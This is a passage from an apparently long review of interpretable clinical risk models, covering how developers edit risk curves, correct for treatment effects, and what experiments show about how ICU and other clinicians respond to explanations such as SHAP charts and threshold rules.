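In an additive model such as an EBM, a developer can change the effect of asthma without retraining. Suppose an EBM trained on the pneumonia patients above assigns the whole effect to the asthma curve, which adds −0.67 to the log-odds for asthmatics and +0.07 for everyone else, and leaves the inhaler curve flat. If the developer sets the asthma curve to zero, the inhaler curve stays flat because the model is not refitted, and everyone then has a predicted risk of about 9.3%. Caruana and colleagues point out that deleting a curve does not raise or lower predictions overall, because the curves are centred on zero.

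Real models seldom separate effects this neatly. When Garve duplicated a column of data, the EBM divided its effect equally between the two copies. An asthma curve may likewise share its effect with an inhaler curve, so deleting the asthma curve would leave part of the effect in the model. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' survey, the share of past heart attacks that one cut-off detected was on average 12.8 percentage points higher in men than in women. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap to 4.3 points, and correlated variables accounted for most of what remained. Also adjusting the baseline risk for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

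In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises developers to keep suspect variables in the model during training and edit their curves afterwards. This makes sense because the distortion is then more likely to appear in the curve labelled with the suspect variable.

#### What doctors changed

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for redrawing a model's risk curves. A doctor on the team used it on a model that predicted which of 26,564 children at a large hospital would receive treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C), perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked. The doctor flattened the dip so that children in this range would not look healthier than they were.

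The doctor forced the risk curve for fast breathing to rise over part of its range but rejected a straight line, which would have erased a plateau. The doctor attributed the plateau to children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but seldom need treatment for sepsis.

The team also edited the pneumonia model, in which risk fell after the age of 100. They set the risk for these patients to that of slightly younger ones. Overall accuracy dropped by only 0.0004, but the edit affected just 28 patients in the sample, and the edited model misclassified two more of them. The tool also showed that the edit disproportionately affected women. Anyone who edits a curve should therefore check the patients it affects, because overall accuracy will hardly change.

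The bigger danger is that the expert is wrong. A doctor might redraw the creatinine curve so that risk keeps rising, reasonably believing that worse kidney function means more danger. This would overstate the risk for people on long-term dialysis, who die less often in the ICU than patients with sudden kidney failure.

Experts also disagree. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model. Five thought one odd-looking stretch of a curve made sense, but two of them still flattened it. One participant warned that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

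#### Why this is hard in an ordinary boosted model

An ordinary boosted model has no single asthma curve to edit, because asthma may appear in hundreds of trees, often below splits on age or urea, so its effect varies between patients. A developer who deleted those splits would have to choose a new value for each merged group. Later trees would still correct for errors that the earlier trees no longer made.

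If an extracted rule list only describes the boosted model, deleting the asthma rule from the list doesn't change the model's predictions. The developer could enter "no asthma" for every patient, but inhaler use might still lower the predicted risk. A single decision tree is easier to repair because the developer can merge the two groups below the asthma split and show their combined death rate.

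### Rebuilding at a landmark time

A model that splits on total length of stay, whole-stay maximums or last values has to be rebuilt using only data available by a chosen landmark time. Editing the old model won't help, because its other splits were fitted alongside data from after that time. The rebuilt model can still contain splits that reflect treatment, since care before and after the landmark affects who survives.

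### Estimating risk under a stated treatment policy

A treatment policy is a rule for who gets a treatment, such as "nobody" or "everyone with a creatinine of at least 3". A patient's risk under a policy is the risk they would have if staff followed that policy.

In the invented ICU, suppose a trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk of death. Call the untreated risk at a creatinine of 4 *r*. Nine in ten of these patients received the treatment, so

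observed risk = 0.1 × r + 0.9 × r/2 = 0.55 × r

The observed risk is 16.5%, so *r*, the untreated risk, is 30%. The same calculation at a creatinine of 3, where one in ten patients received the treatment, gives 20%. The developer has recovered both untreated risks using the misleading records and one number from outside them.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. The developer fixes the treatment's effect at a causal estimate, often from trials, and fits the rest of the model to the data. An ordinary model estimates the effect from the records, and Sperrin and colleagues note that for blood-pressure drugs the estimated direction is commonly wrong.

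*Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) found a similar problem in models fitted to data from single hospitals. Under simulated changes in risk factors such as smoking, predicted risk moved in the expected direction in all 33 models when the method anchored the effects, but in only 19 to 29 when it did not. Even when the direction is right, the size of the effect may still be wrong.

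The estimated untreated risk depends heavily on the treatment effect taken from the trial. If the treatment had no effect, the untreated risk at 4 would be 16.5%, not 30%. The trial's result must also apply to the ICU's patients, and the trial must have tested the policy in question. For example, the early-dialysis trial compared two ways of deciding when to start dialysis, so it can't be used to estimate the risk without dialysis.

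When a model makes repeated predictions, it can also count a treatment's benefit twice. In an example from Sperrin and colleagues, a patient's blood pressure falls from 140 to 130 on a drug, and the model lowers the predicted risk once for the drug and again for the lower pressure. Their simplest solution is to keep using the pressure from before treatment, which assumes that it would not have changed without the drug. That assumption may be tolerable in preventive care, the setting of their study, but an ICU patient's untreated blood pressure could change within minutes.

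### Why a good repair can look worse

The usual test data contain the same distortion as the training data, so a model scores better on them if it reproduces the distortion. In the invented ICU, the misleading split has an AUROC of 0.52. A model with the correct untreated risks has an AUROC of 0.48, which is worse than guessing, because it ranks the patients at 4 above those at 3. Yet using the correct risks to allocate 1,000 treatments would result in 50 fewer deaths than using the misleading risks.

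A correct repair can therefore lower AUROC, but so can a careless edit. To judge the repair, the team needs evidence about the effects of treatment.

### Evidence that a threshold should guide treatment

The best evidence for a threshold is a trial that randomly assigns patients to different thresholds, and ICU doctors have one for blood transfusion. The guideline *Management and prevention of anemia (acute bleeding excluded) in adult critical care* describes a Canadian trial that assigned 838 patients to transfusion at a haemoglobin of either 7 or 10 g/dL. The lower threshold reduced average blood use from 5.6 units to 2.6. *TRansfusion strategies in Acute brain INjured patients (TRAIN)* reports that 19% of patients died within 30 days with the lower threshold and 23% with the higher one, which was not a significant difference. The guideline recommends a threshold of 7 g/dL for ICU patients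 in general.

*The bloody mess of red blood cell transfusion* describes an observational study in which transfused patients died more often in the raw data but survived more often after statistical adjustment. The study's investigators suggested that safer blood preparation explained the difference from the trial, but unrecorded differences between patients could also have contributed. Even a tested threshold may not suit every patient, and the TRAIN investigators planned a separate trial for patients with brain injuries.

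#### Comparing patients on either side of a cut-off

Where staff follow a cut-off, analysts can compare patients just below it with those just above. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. Suppose patients in the invented ICU with a creatinine very close to 3.5 have a 25% risk untreated and 12.5% treated:

| Creatinine | Share treated | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 3.5 | 10% | 23.75% |
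| Just above 3.5 | 90% | 13.75% |

Risk falls by 10 percentage points while the share of patients treated rises by 80 points. Dividing 10 by 0.8 gives 12.5 points, the treatment's true effect at the cut-off.

The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- **Similar patients.** Those on either side must otherwise have much the same outlook. Random measurement error helps, as *Effect of eligibility for referral following mass screening for severe acute malnutrition* explains, because it partly decides who falls on which side.
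- **No other change at the cut-off.** If a creatinine of 3.5 also triggers a visit from a kidney specialist, the analyst cannot separate the two effects. *Impact of a non-contributory pension for older adults on hospitalisations and mortality* recommends checking for sudden changes in patients' characteristics and in the number of people at each value.
- **Honest measurements.** *Community-Based BMI Screening for Overweight and Obesity in Adults* warns that field workers might inflate readings to push people over the line. A nurse could do this more easily with a counted respiratory rate than with a laboratory creatinine.
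- **Enough patients near the line.** A wider range includes more patients but makes them less alike.

The result applies only near the cut-off. It can show that treatment helps at 3.5, but not that doctors should start at 3.

A hospital can use the same design when a model's predicted risk triggers an action. Updating the model complicates the design because earlier patients' results then influence who gets treated later. To handle this, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk*, calculate the score each patient would have received under earlier versions of the model. In a simulated prevention programme that kept adjusting its threshold, they estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. They have not shown that this method works in an ICU.

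### A written record for each rule

Whichever option the team chooses, later users need to know what the rule is for and what is wrong with it. Wang and colleagues' tool stores the time of each edit, an identifier and a reason, so that others can check or reverse it. A short record can do the same for a printed rule. For Leiden's potassium rule, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | At least 6 potassium measurements in the first 24 hours, and not admitted after heart or chest surgery: 13.1% readmitted within seven days |
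| Source | 1,979 patients who met the rule at one Dutch hospital, admitted 2011–2020; no test in other hospitals |
| Intended use | Forecasting readmissions at ICU discharge; not for deciding whom to keep in the ICU |
| Known distortion | The 6 is a number of tests, not a potassium level, and depends on how often staff check blood gases |
| Changes made | None |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the unit changes its testing routine |

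## What clinicians do when shown rules and other explanations in experiments

Even a well-documented rule can fail at the bedside if clinicians misread it, ignore it or trust it too much. Developers seldom find out whether this happens. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites a review of 512 articles on explaining AI models. Almost 60% of the articles included no evaluation of their explanations, and only 8% included a qualitative evaluation with experts in the relevant field. Nguyen and Mittal, for example, supplied SHAP values with their ICU models but did not test how clinicians understood or used them.

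Existing experiments measure four outcomes: whether clinicians like an explanation, whether they understand it, whether they follow the advice by moving closer to the model's estimate, and whether they make better decisions. Liking is the easiest to measure because a questionnaire is enough, but patients benefit only if decisions improve.

### Clinicians' opinions of rules and trees

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, compared a threshold rule directly with other explanations. They interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All 15 saw the same patient, whose risk of suddenly worsening heart failure came from a random forest that used seven blood results. The screen explained the risk in three ways:

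- **A SHAP bar chart** showed how much each blood result contributed.
- **A counterfactual table** listed three hypothetical sets of blood results that would have changed the prediction.
- **An anchor**, which is a short threshold rule, gave conditions under which the model reaches its prediction. This one used two blood results and put the risk at 67% to 100%.

Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked the anchor last. Ten complained that a rule with two blood results was too simple or gave them no new information. Four objected to the wide risk band because it would not help them decide which of two high-risk patients to see first.

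Eleven of the same participants also found the anchor useful in some way, and ten said it improved their understanding of the prediction. One cardiologist liked having "cut-offs I can keep at hand", and another thought the format would suit a discharge letter to a general practitioner. The anchor may have caused the least confusion. Four participants were unsure about some aspect of it, such as where the thresholds came from, compared with seven for SHAP, and six at first misread the counterfactual table as one patient's results over time. But Haas and colleagues asked participants whether they understood and did not test them, so a confident misreading would have counted as understanding.

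The ranking is also a poor guide to threshold rules in general. The anchor was a line of text about two variables, while SHAP was a coloured chart of more variables. Each participant saw only one example of each. A rule with four conditions and a narrower risk band might have ranked higher.

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format*, explained a cancer risk calculator to members of the public and to medical students, using either SHAP or a simpler method that resets one variable at a time to a healthy value and reports the change in risk. People said they understood and trusted the simpler method more than the SHAP chart, but only when it was presented as text. When it was presented as a chart, it had no advantage. The clinicians in Haas and colleagues' study preferred the chart to text, so neither format is always better. Because format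 can affect the results, a fair test of rules would have to keep it the same.

#### Reading a prediction as a treatment plan

Some of the cardiologists took the explanations as treatment advice, although the model only predicted risk. One said the counterfactual table shows "which therapeutic paths we should pursue" to lower the patient's risk. Another would consider the SHAP chart when choosing drug doses. A third warned that the table might prompt someone to give a transfusion just to raise the haemoglobin. None of these comments was about the anchor, but clinicians could easily make the same mistake with a rule that has a urea threshold.

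#### How long a rule should be

Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from fields such as surgery, oncology and general practice. The clinicians saw a made-up example explained with SHAP, counterfactuals and a set of short rules, where each rule had a weight that set how much it affected the prediction. They again tended to prefer SHAP, though some found it suspiciously simple. They thought the rules resembled the way doctors reason, and said seeing how the model decides made its prediction more believable. Two of the ten who commented said a large number of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot.

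The cardiologists found that one rule with two conditions gave too little information, while these clinicians worried about having too many rules. A set like the five Leiden rules might avoid both problems, but neither team varied the number of rules or conditions, so we can only guess at the right length.

#### Small trees for single patients

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-boosted model to predict whether COVID-19 patients at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, needed admission or could go home. A program called AraucanaXAI explained each prediction by generating artificial patients similar to the real one and growing a small surrogate decision tree for that group of similar patients. The trees agreed with the boosted model in 48 of 50 cases. In the other two, the tree gave a different answer from the one it was supposed to explain.

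Ten doctors each reviewed ten patients. For every patient, they saw a SHAP chart, a tree and an explanation from a separate Bayesian network model. The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP for 72% of patients. The emergency doctors were more divided, choosing SHAP for 44% and the tree for 36%. One emergency doctor, who thought aloud during the task, said the trees were like the mental flowcharts that emergency staff already have. The two doctors who thought aloud spent an average of over 30 seconds on each tree and 17 seconds on each SHAP chart.

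More worryingly, the doctors agreed with 86% of the model's predictions. Bergomi and colleagues had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the doctors knew that some would be. Even if the doctors accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%).

The experiment does not show that the trees caused this, because the doctors gave their verdict only after seeing all three explanations, and nobody recorded what they would have decided without help. The five correct predictions always came first, which may have built trust. The experiment also counted a prediction as wrong when it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Many of those cases were probably borderline, so it may have been reasonable for a doctor to agree with the model.

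#### ICU doctors who rejected a rule they understood

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing threshold rules in intensive care. Four ICU doctors in Dresden saw a mock-up of a system that recommends ventilator settings. One screen explained the recommendation with an if-then rule in one version and a decision tree in another.

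The four doctors correctly described what the rule meant. Three agreed that it was easy to understand and looked good, and the fourth did not answer. But all four said it was unsuitable for clinical work and asked the team to remove it. Three warned in written comments of a false sense of security. The team therefore did not show the rule to the nurses in the study, so it did not get the opinions of the staff who spend the most time at the bedside.

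The doctors had two main objections. They disliked that the rule only roughly approximated a more complicated model, which is a good argument against surrogate trees but not against the Leiden rules, which are the whole model. They also feared that inexperienced colleagues would memorise thresholds that nobody had clinically validated, a concern that applies to any learned rule, however faithful it is to its model. Four doctors, all of whom had helped with the project, are too few to show how common these views are.

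Jung and colleagues did not measure decisions. No ICU experiment appears to have compared the decisions clinicians make when shown a threshold rule with those they make without an explanation, although a small one would be easy to miss. The available ICU experiments on decisions used other kinds of explanation.

### Whether explanations make doctors follow advice

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, gave 32 anaesthesia and ICU doctors in Vienna the records of 59 critically ill patients on ordinary wards. The doctors estimated each patient's chance of surviving if admitted to the ICU, saw a computer's estimate, and then gave a second estimate of their own. The team measured the computer's influence by the weight of advice:

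weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A doctor who starts at 60%, sees advice of 40% and ends at 55% has moved 5 points out of a possible 20, which gives a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely.

For a random half of the evaluations, the screen also showed a chart of the factors that supposedly influenced the estimate. The estimate was the same with or without the chart, so this design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. The chart made no clear difference, with a median weight of advice of 0.31 with it and 0.35 without it. In 30% of cases the doctors did not move toward the estimate at all, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway to it.

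The chart did affect how much the doctors said they trusted the system. When asked 8 to 14 months later, they recalled a median trust of 7 out of 10 for the version with explanations and 4 for the version without. Yet the chart's values were random and some of its factors were fictional. It apparently led doctors to remember trusting the system more, although they had followed its advice no more closely. Some participants had noticed that certain factors looked odd, so a genuine explanation might have had more influence. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on trust ratings than against using explanations.

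The advice typically moved a survival estimate by only 4 percentage points, but that could be enough to affect treatment. The doctors also had to choose between ICU admission and palliative care for each patient, and they were equally likely to choose either when their survival estimate was about 51%. In the team's statistical model, an estimate 4 points higher corresponds to about a 64% chance of admission.

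#### Doses for patients with sepsis

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 86 ICU doctors. Each doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and a drug to support blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis. The advice came from the AI Clinician, which learned a dosing policy from the records of 17,083 patients in MIMIC-III. It uses reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of treatments that led to the best outcomes. It is not a tree model, and its explanation listed important variables without thresholds.

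| What the doctor saw besides the patient's data | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in blood-pressure drug (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses chosen by other doctors | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI advice with important variables | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes in dose are relative to doctors who saw only the patient's data, and increases and decreases are counted alike. AI advice clearly changed the doses, but adding the list of variables had no further effect. Several doctors commented that some of the listed variables made no physiological sense. The advice alone may also have already persuaded everyone who could be persuaded.

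Afterwards the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely, so a developer could not have used the ratings to predict behaviour. Nobody knows the correct dose for such patients, so the experiment could not show whether the changes in dose were improvements.

#### Blood orders before surgery

One experiment outside intensive care did find that explanations made doctors follow advice more. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes 63 physicians and surgeons who had experience of ordering blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice, in six cases for each of three formats:

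| Format | Weight of advice | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | about 0.5 | 60 |
| Result and SHAP | about 0.6 | 69 |
| Result, SHAP and a clinical interpretation | about 0.7 | 73 |

The clinical interpretation may have worked because it put the SHAP values into terms that doctors use. But it also gave doctors more medical information, and they may have responded to that rather than to the explanation of how the model worked. A threshold rule shown without comment offers much less than a clinical interpretation, so this result does not mean that a rule would have the same effect.

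Here too, clinicians could be more satisfied with an explanation without clearly following the advice more. Among clinicians in surgical departments, average satisfaction with the explanation rose from 18 when they saw only the result to 31 when they saw the clinical interpretation. Their weight of advice rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among emergency clinicians, weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.83.

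Other results are less favourable to explanations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, health professionals were no more satisfied, trusting or confident in their understanding when explanations accompanied a model's output. Rago and colleagues describe a similar result with British general practitioners and a cancer risk calculator. Seeing the calculator's estimate changed the doctors' inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. When a later study added a chart of the important variables, the doctors neither trusted nor used the calculator more.

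### When the advice is wrong

The doctors ordering blood followed advice more when it came with a clinical interpretation. Whether that improves decisions depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients, and the model is right about 60 of them. An explanation leads the doctor to switch to the model's answer for 20 more patients, regardless of who is right. On average, this corrects 12 decisions and spoils 8. If the model is right about only 40 patients, the same explanation corrects 8 decisions and spoils 12.

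An explanation is more useful if it helps doctors tell good advice from bad. A threshold rule might do this by showing the reason for a warning, which a risk of 50% alone does not. For example, if the screen shows "high risk because urea is at least 12" for a patient who has been on dialysis for years, a doctor can see that the urea is normal for this patient and discount the warning.

#### Dangerous doses in a simulated ICU

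Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice. They put 38 ICU doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis. The researchers made up the advice to resemble a reinforcement-learning system's. For two of the six patients, they made it plainly unsafe, for example by recommending a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for someone whose pressure was already high.

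The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse tried to persuade them, they changed their dose only 5% of the time.

These numbers are reassuring, with two qualifications. First, the doses were extreme, and doctors would probably accept moderately bad advice more often. In their dosing study, Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Second, the ICU doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, they would stop about 42 of those and about 276 safe ones. That might do little harm if the doctors' own plans were also good, but the system would contribute much less.

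Every recommendation came with four explanations at once, including a list of important variables and a forecast of the change in mortality. None was a threshold rule. Because no doctor saw advice without any, the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped anyone spot the danger.

Eye-tracking glasses worn by 19 of the same 38 doctors provided indirect evidence. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, found that the doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. This 25% increase could be due to chance, and the team acknowledges that the sample was too small to establish whether doctors looked at the explanations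 more when the advice was unsafe. How useful the doctors said an explanation was did not match how often they looked at it.

#### Explanations that fail to expose errors

Röber and colleagues report that two other groups of researchers, including Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, found that explanations did not help people identify incorrect predictions. Haas and colleagues describe a more mixed result from radiology. Doctors who saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, were more accurate overall than doctors who saw only the model's predictions, but they were also less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong. Images are very different from threshold rules, so these experiments are mainly a reason to test rules on wrong predictions as well as right ones.

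Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, did this with explanations that included something like rules. They asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had already scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst). The advice was correct two times out of three, and it came with one of four kinds of explanation:

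| Explanation | Average score with correct advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A placebo: "recommendations are based on patients' ICD-9 codes" | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four relevant features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules written by experts | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 without advice. Wrong advice lowered their scores, and correct advice did not clearly raise them. Scores were lowest when wrong advice came with a list of patient features. These scores were significantly lower than those without advice, but not significantly lower than those for wrong advice without an explanation, so the list may not have added to the harm from the advice.

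Among the explanations for wrong advice, the expert rules scored highest, but the differences between explanations were small enough to be due to chance. A real difference would fit the idea that a doctor can check a rule against the patient. However, these rules were unlike learned thresholds, because two specialists had written them from clinical knowledge, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

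Clinicians' ratings of the recommendations again did not match their choices. Those more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful, but those who described themselves as extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all.

### A trial that would test threshold rules

Sorting these experiments by what they showed clinicians and what they measured makes the missing study easy to see:

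| Study | Threshold rules? | Liking or trust | Understanding | Following advice | Better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | Yes, one short rule | Yes | Self-rated | No | No |
| Röber and colleagues | Short weighted rules | Yes | Opinions only | No | No |
| Bergomi and colleagues | Yes, small trees | Yes | Self-rated | Agreement only, after three explanations | No |
| Jung and colleagues | Yes, a rule and a tree | Yes | One question and a rating | No | No |
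| Rago and colleagues | No | Yes | Tested and self-rated | No | No |
| Laxar and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nagendran and colleagues, dosing | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Festor and colleagues, with the eye-tracking | No | Yes | No | Yes | Unsafe advice stopped, but no comparison without explanations |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
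| Jacobs and colleagues | Expert-written rules only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No study in the table measured whether learned threshold rules improve decisions. A trial could test this on the common ICU decision of whether a patient is ready to move to an ordinary ward. The model should be a short rule set like the one from Leiden, so that the rule on the screen is the actual reason for the prediction. This would remove the Dresden doctors' objection to approximations.

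The trial would randomly assign clinicians to four groups, all of whom judge the same 20 patients:

| Group | What the screen adds to the patient's record |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | The predicted risk of readmission |
| 3 | The same risk and the rule behind it |
| 4 | The same risk and an empty sentence, such as "This estimate uses test results and vital signs" |

The main comparison is between groups 2 and 3, because only the rule differs. Group 4 tests whether the rule's content matters or whether any sentence beside the number would have the same effect. This check is sensible because doctors in Vienna came to trust a chart of random values. Everyone should decide twice, before and after the screen changes. Group 1 also decides twice, because a second look at the record can change a doctor's mind without any advice.

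Most of the experiments above showed each clinician several kinds of explanation, a design that needs fewer participants. This design would be a mistake with threshold rules, because a doctor who has just learned that 24 is a warning threshold for respiratory rate may apply it to the next patient, even if the screen for that patient shows only a predicted risk.

#### Choosing the patients

Before the trial, a panel of ICU specialists who have not seen the model should decide which of the 20 patients are ready to leave the ICU. Jacobs and colleagues set their standard this way. The trial could instead score clinicians' estimates of prognosis against published evidence, as *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* describes for patients with lung cancer. A panel is better for discharge decisions because a patient's risk alone does not show whether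 another day in the ICU would help.

The model's advice should agree with the panel for 12 patients and disagree for eight. For four of those eight, the rule should reveal the error. These might include the patient on long-term dialysis and a patient whose urea peaked a week ago but has returned to normal. For the other four, the rule should not reveal the error, for instance because the patient has become confused overnight and the model does not use that information. If rules help doctors catch errors by letting them check the reason, group 3 should do better than group 2 on the four patients whose rules reveal the error, but not on the other four. The patients should come in random order, so that a run of good advice at the start does not make doctors less careful.

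#### What to measure

The main outcome is how often the clinicians' final decisions match the panel's, reported separately for right and wrong advice. Weight of advice can show how the clinicians reached those decisions.

Testing whether clinicians understand an explanation requires questions with correct answers. For example, a study could ask how many of 100 similar patients would return to the ICU, or whether giving an opioid to slow the patient's breathing would make discharge safer. Clinicians can rate trust and usefulness last, mainly so that researchers can check whether those ratings predict anything.

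The trial should end with a few patients whom every group assesses without computer help. If clinicians from group 3 call a patient with a respiratory rate of 25 unsafe to move and the panel disagrees, they have learned to rely too heavily on the threshold. This would test the Dresden doctors' fear about inexperienced colleagues, which nobody seems to have measured.

#### How many clinicians it would take

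A trial with about 60 clinicians in each of the four groups, or 240 in total, would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement in correct decisions on the eight patients with wrong advice. This assumes that clinicians who see only the risk decide correctly for 60% of those patients, and that their underlying ability varies with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Jacobs and colleagues recruited about that many antidepressant prescribers online in two days, but ICU clinicians are harder to find. A smaller trial could drop group 4 but should keep group 2, because without it nobody could separate the effect of the rule from that of the prediction.

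Results for right and wrong advice need to be reported separately because the trial would contain far more errors than a decent model makes. For example, the rule might improve decisions by 10 percentage points when the advice is wrong but worsen them by 3 points when it is right, because doctors find reasons to doubt correct predictions. With 8 wrong cases in 20, the trial would show an overall gain of 2.2 points. On a ward where the model is wrong about one patient in ten, the same rule would cause a loss of 1.7 points.

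## What happened when tree-based predictions were used in hospitals

A few hospitals have used tree-based predictions on working wards, where staff also have other alarms, other patients and their own knowledge to consider. The two modern tools described here, a sepsis alert and an aid to ICU discharge, did not show threshold rules to staff. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about such rules, though they are direct evidence about tree-based predictions.

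### The coronary-care tree

The oldest example is a small decision tree for patients with a suspected heart attack. It helps a doctor choose between the coronary care unit, an ICU for heart patients, and an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. It asks up to three questions:

1. Does the heart tracing show a change in the ST segment, the part that shifts when heart muscle is short of oxygen? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
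2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary monitored bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of a few other warning signs, such as a previous heart attack? One is enough for the coronary care unit.

*What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) reports a trial in which junior doctors at a 100-bed rural hospital were given cards with probability charts from an existing prediction tool every other week. Among 89 patients, the cards made no clear difference to who went to the coronary care unit. The tree also comes from this paper, and people often cite it as a simple rule that works in practice, but the trial did not test it.

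Use of the unit had already fallen at least six months before the trial, after a talk that explained the tool. The odds that a patient would go there dropped by 83%, which would cut a share of 80%, for example, to about 40%. Doctors became as accurate as the tool at its best setting, whether or not they had a card in their pocket.

Green and Mehr suggest that the talk drew the doctors' attention to the findings that matter. An editorial, *Making decisions about admitting patient* (1997), credits focused teaching about a few sensible variables, followed by informal reminders at regular reviews. If either is right, doctors may benefit from learning a short rule even if they never look at it again. A bad rule would also be harder to withdraw, because doctors may remember it after it is removed from the screen.

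All this is weak evidence for the tree. No group of doctors in the trial was assigned to use it. The drop after the talk is a before-and-after comparison at one small hospital, where other things may have changed too.

*Decision rule improves cardiac triage* describes a larger before-and-after test of another chest-pain rule. Among patients without major complications, the share doctors sent to less intensive beds rose from 21% to 36%. Of the patients with complications, 33 of 35 went to a coronary care or heart-monitoring unit, compared with 8 of 9 before the rule was introduced. Nine patients are far too few to show that the rule was safe. The whole gain came from different decisions about very low-risk patients, whom the rule seems to have helped doctors keep out of scarce beds. There is no sign that it helped doctors identify sick patients.

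### The sepsis alert in Philadelphia

The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals used a random forest to warn of severe sepsis and septic shock on ordinary wards. Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019), in *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, trained 100 trees with Gini splits on 162,212 hospital stays, 950 of which met a strict definition of sepsis. The trees could use 587 variables.

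The team chose a cut-off on predicted risk that would produce about ten alerts a day across three hospitals. In a later group of 10,448 patients, the forest flagged 347. The published percentages imply that about 100 of these patients developed severe sepsis or septic shock, and that the forest did not flag nearly 290 others who also developed it.

Each alert came with the patient's recent laboratory results and 48 hours of vital signs, but did not show which variables had triggered it. Nurses received it in the electronic record, while doctors and a rapid-response nurse received a text message. They had to examine the patient but could decide what to do next.

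A short rule could hardly have summarised this forest, because even the most important variable, the latest diastolic blood pressure, had a weight of only 0.016. If the weights add up to 1, as they normally do in scikit-learn, the top 20 variables account for only a quarter of the total. Those 20 include several versions of the same measurement, such as four summaries of blood urea nitrogen, so they represent fewer than 20 distinct signals. The third most important variable was whether the patient was under the care of the lung service, which reflects the hospital's organisation as much as the patient's condition.

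For five and a half months the forest ran silently, and for almost eight months it sent alerts. Giannini and colleagues compared the patients it flagged in the two periods at two of the hospitals:

| | Silent period (1,540 patients) | Alert period (2,137 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 3 hours | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Extra intravenous fluid within 3 hours | 21.7% | 25.5% |
| Any antibiotic within 3 hours | 17.3% | 16.9% |
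| Moved to the ICU at any time after the alert | 25.6% | 26.1% |
| Median time to ICU transfer, among those moved | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| Died in hospital | 10.6% | 10.3% |

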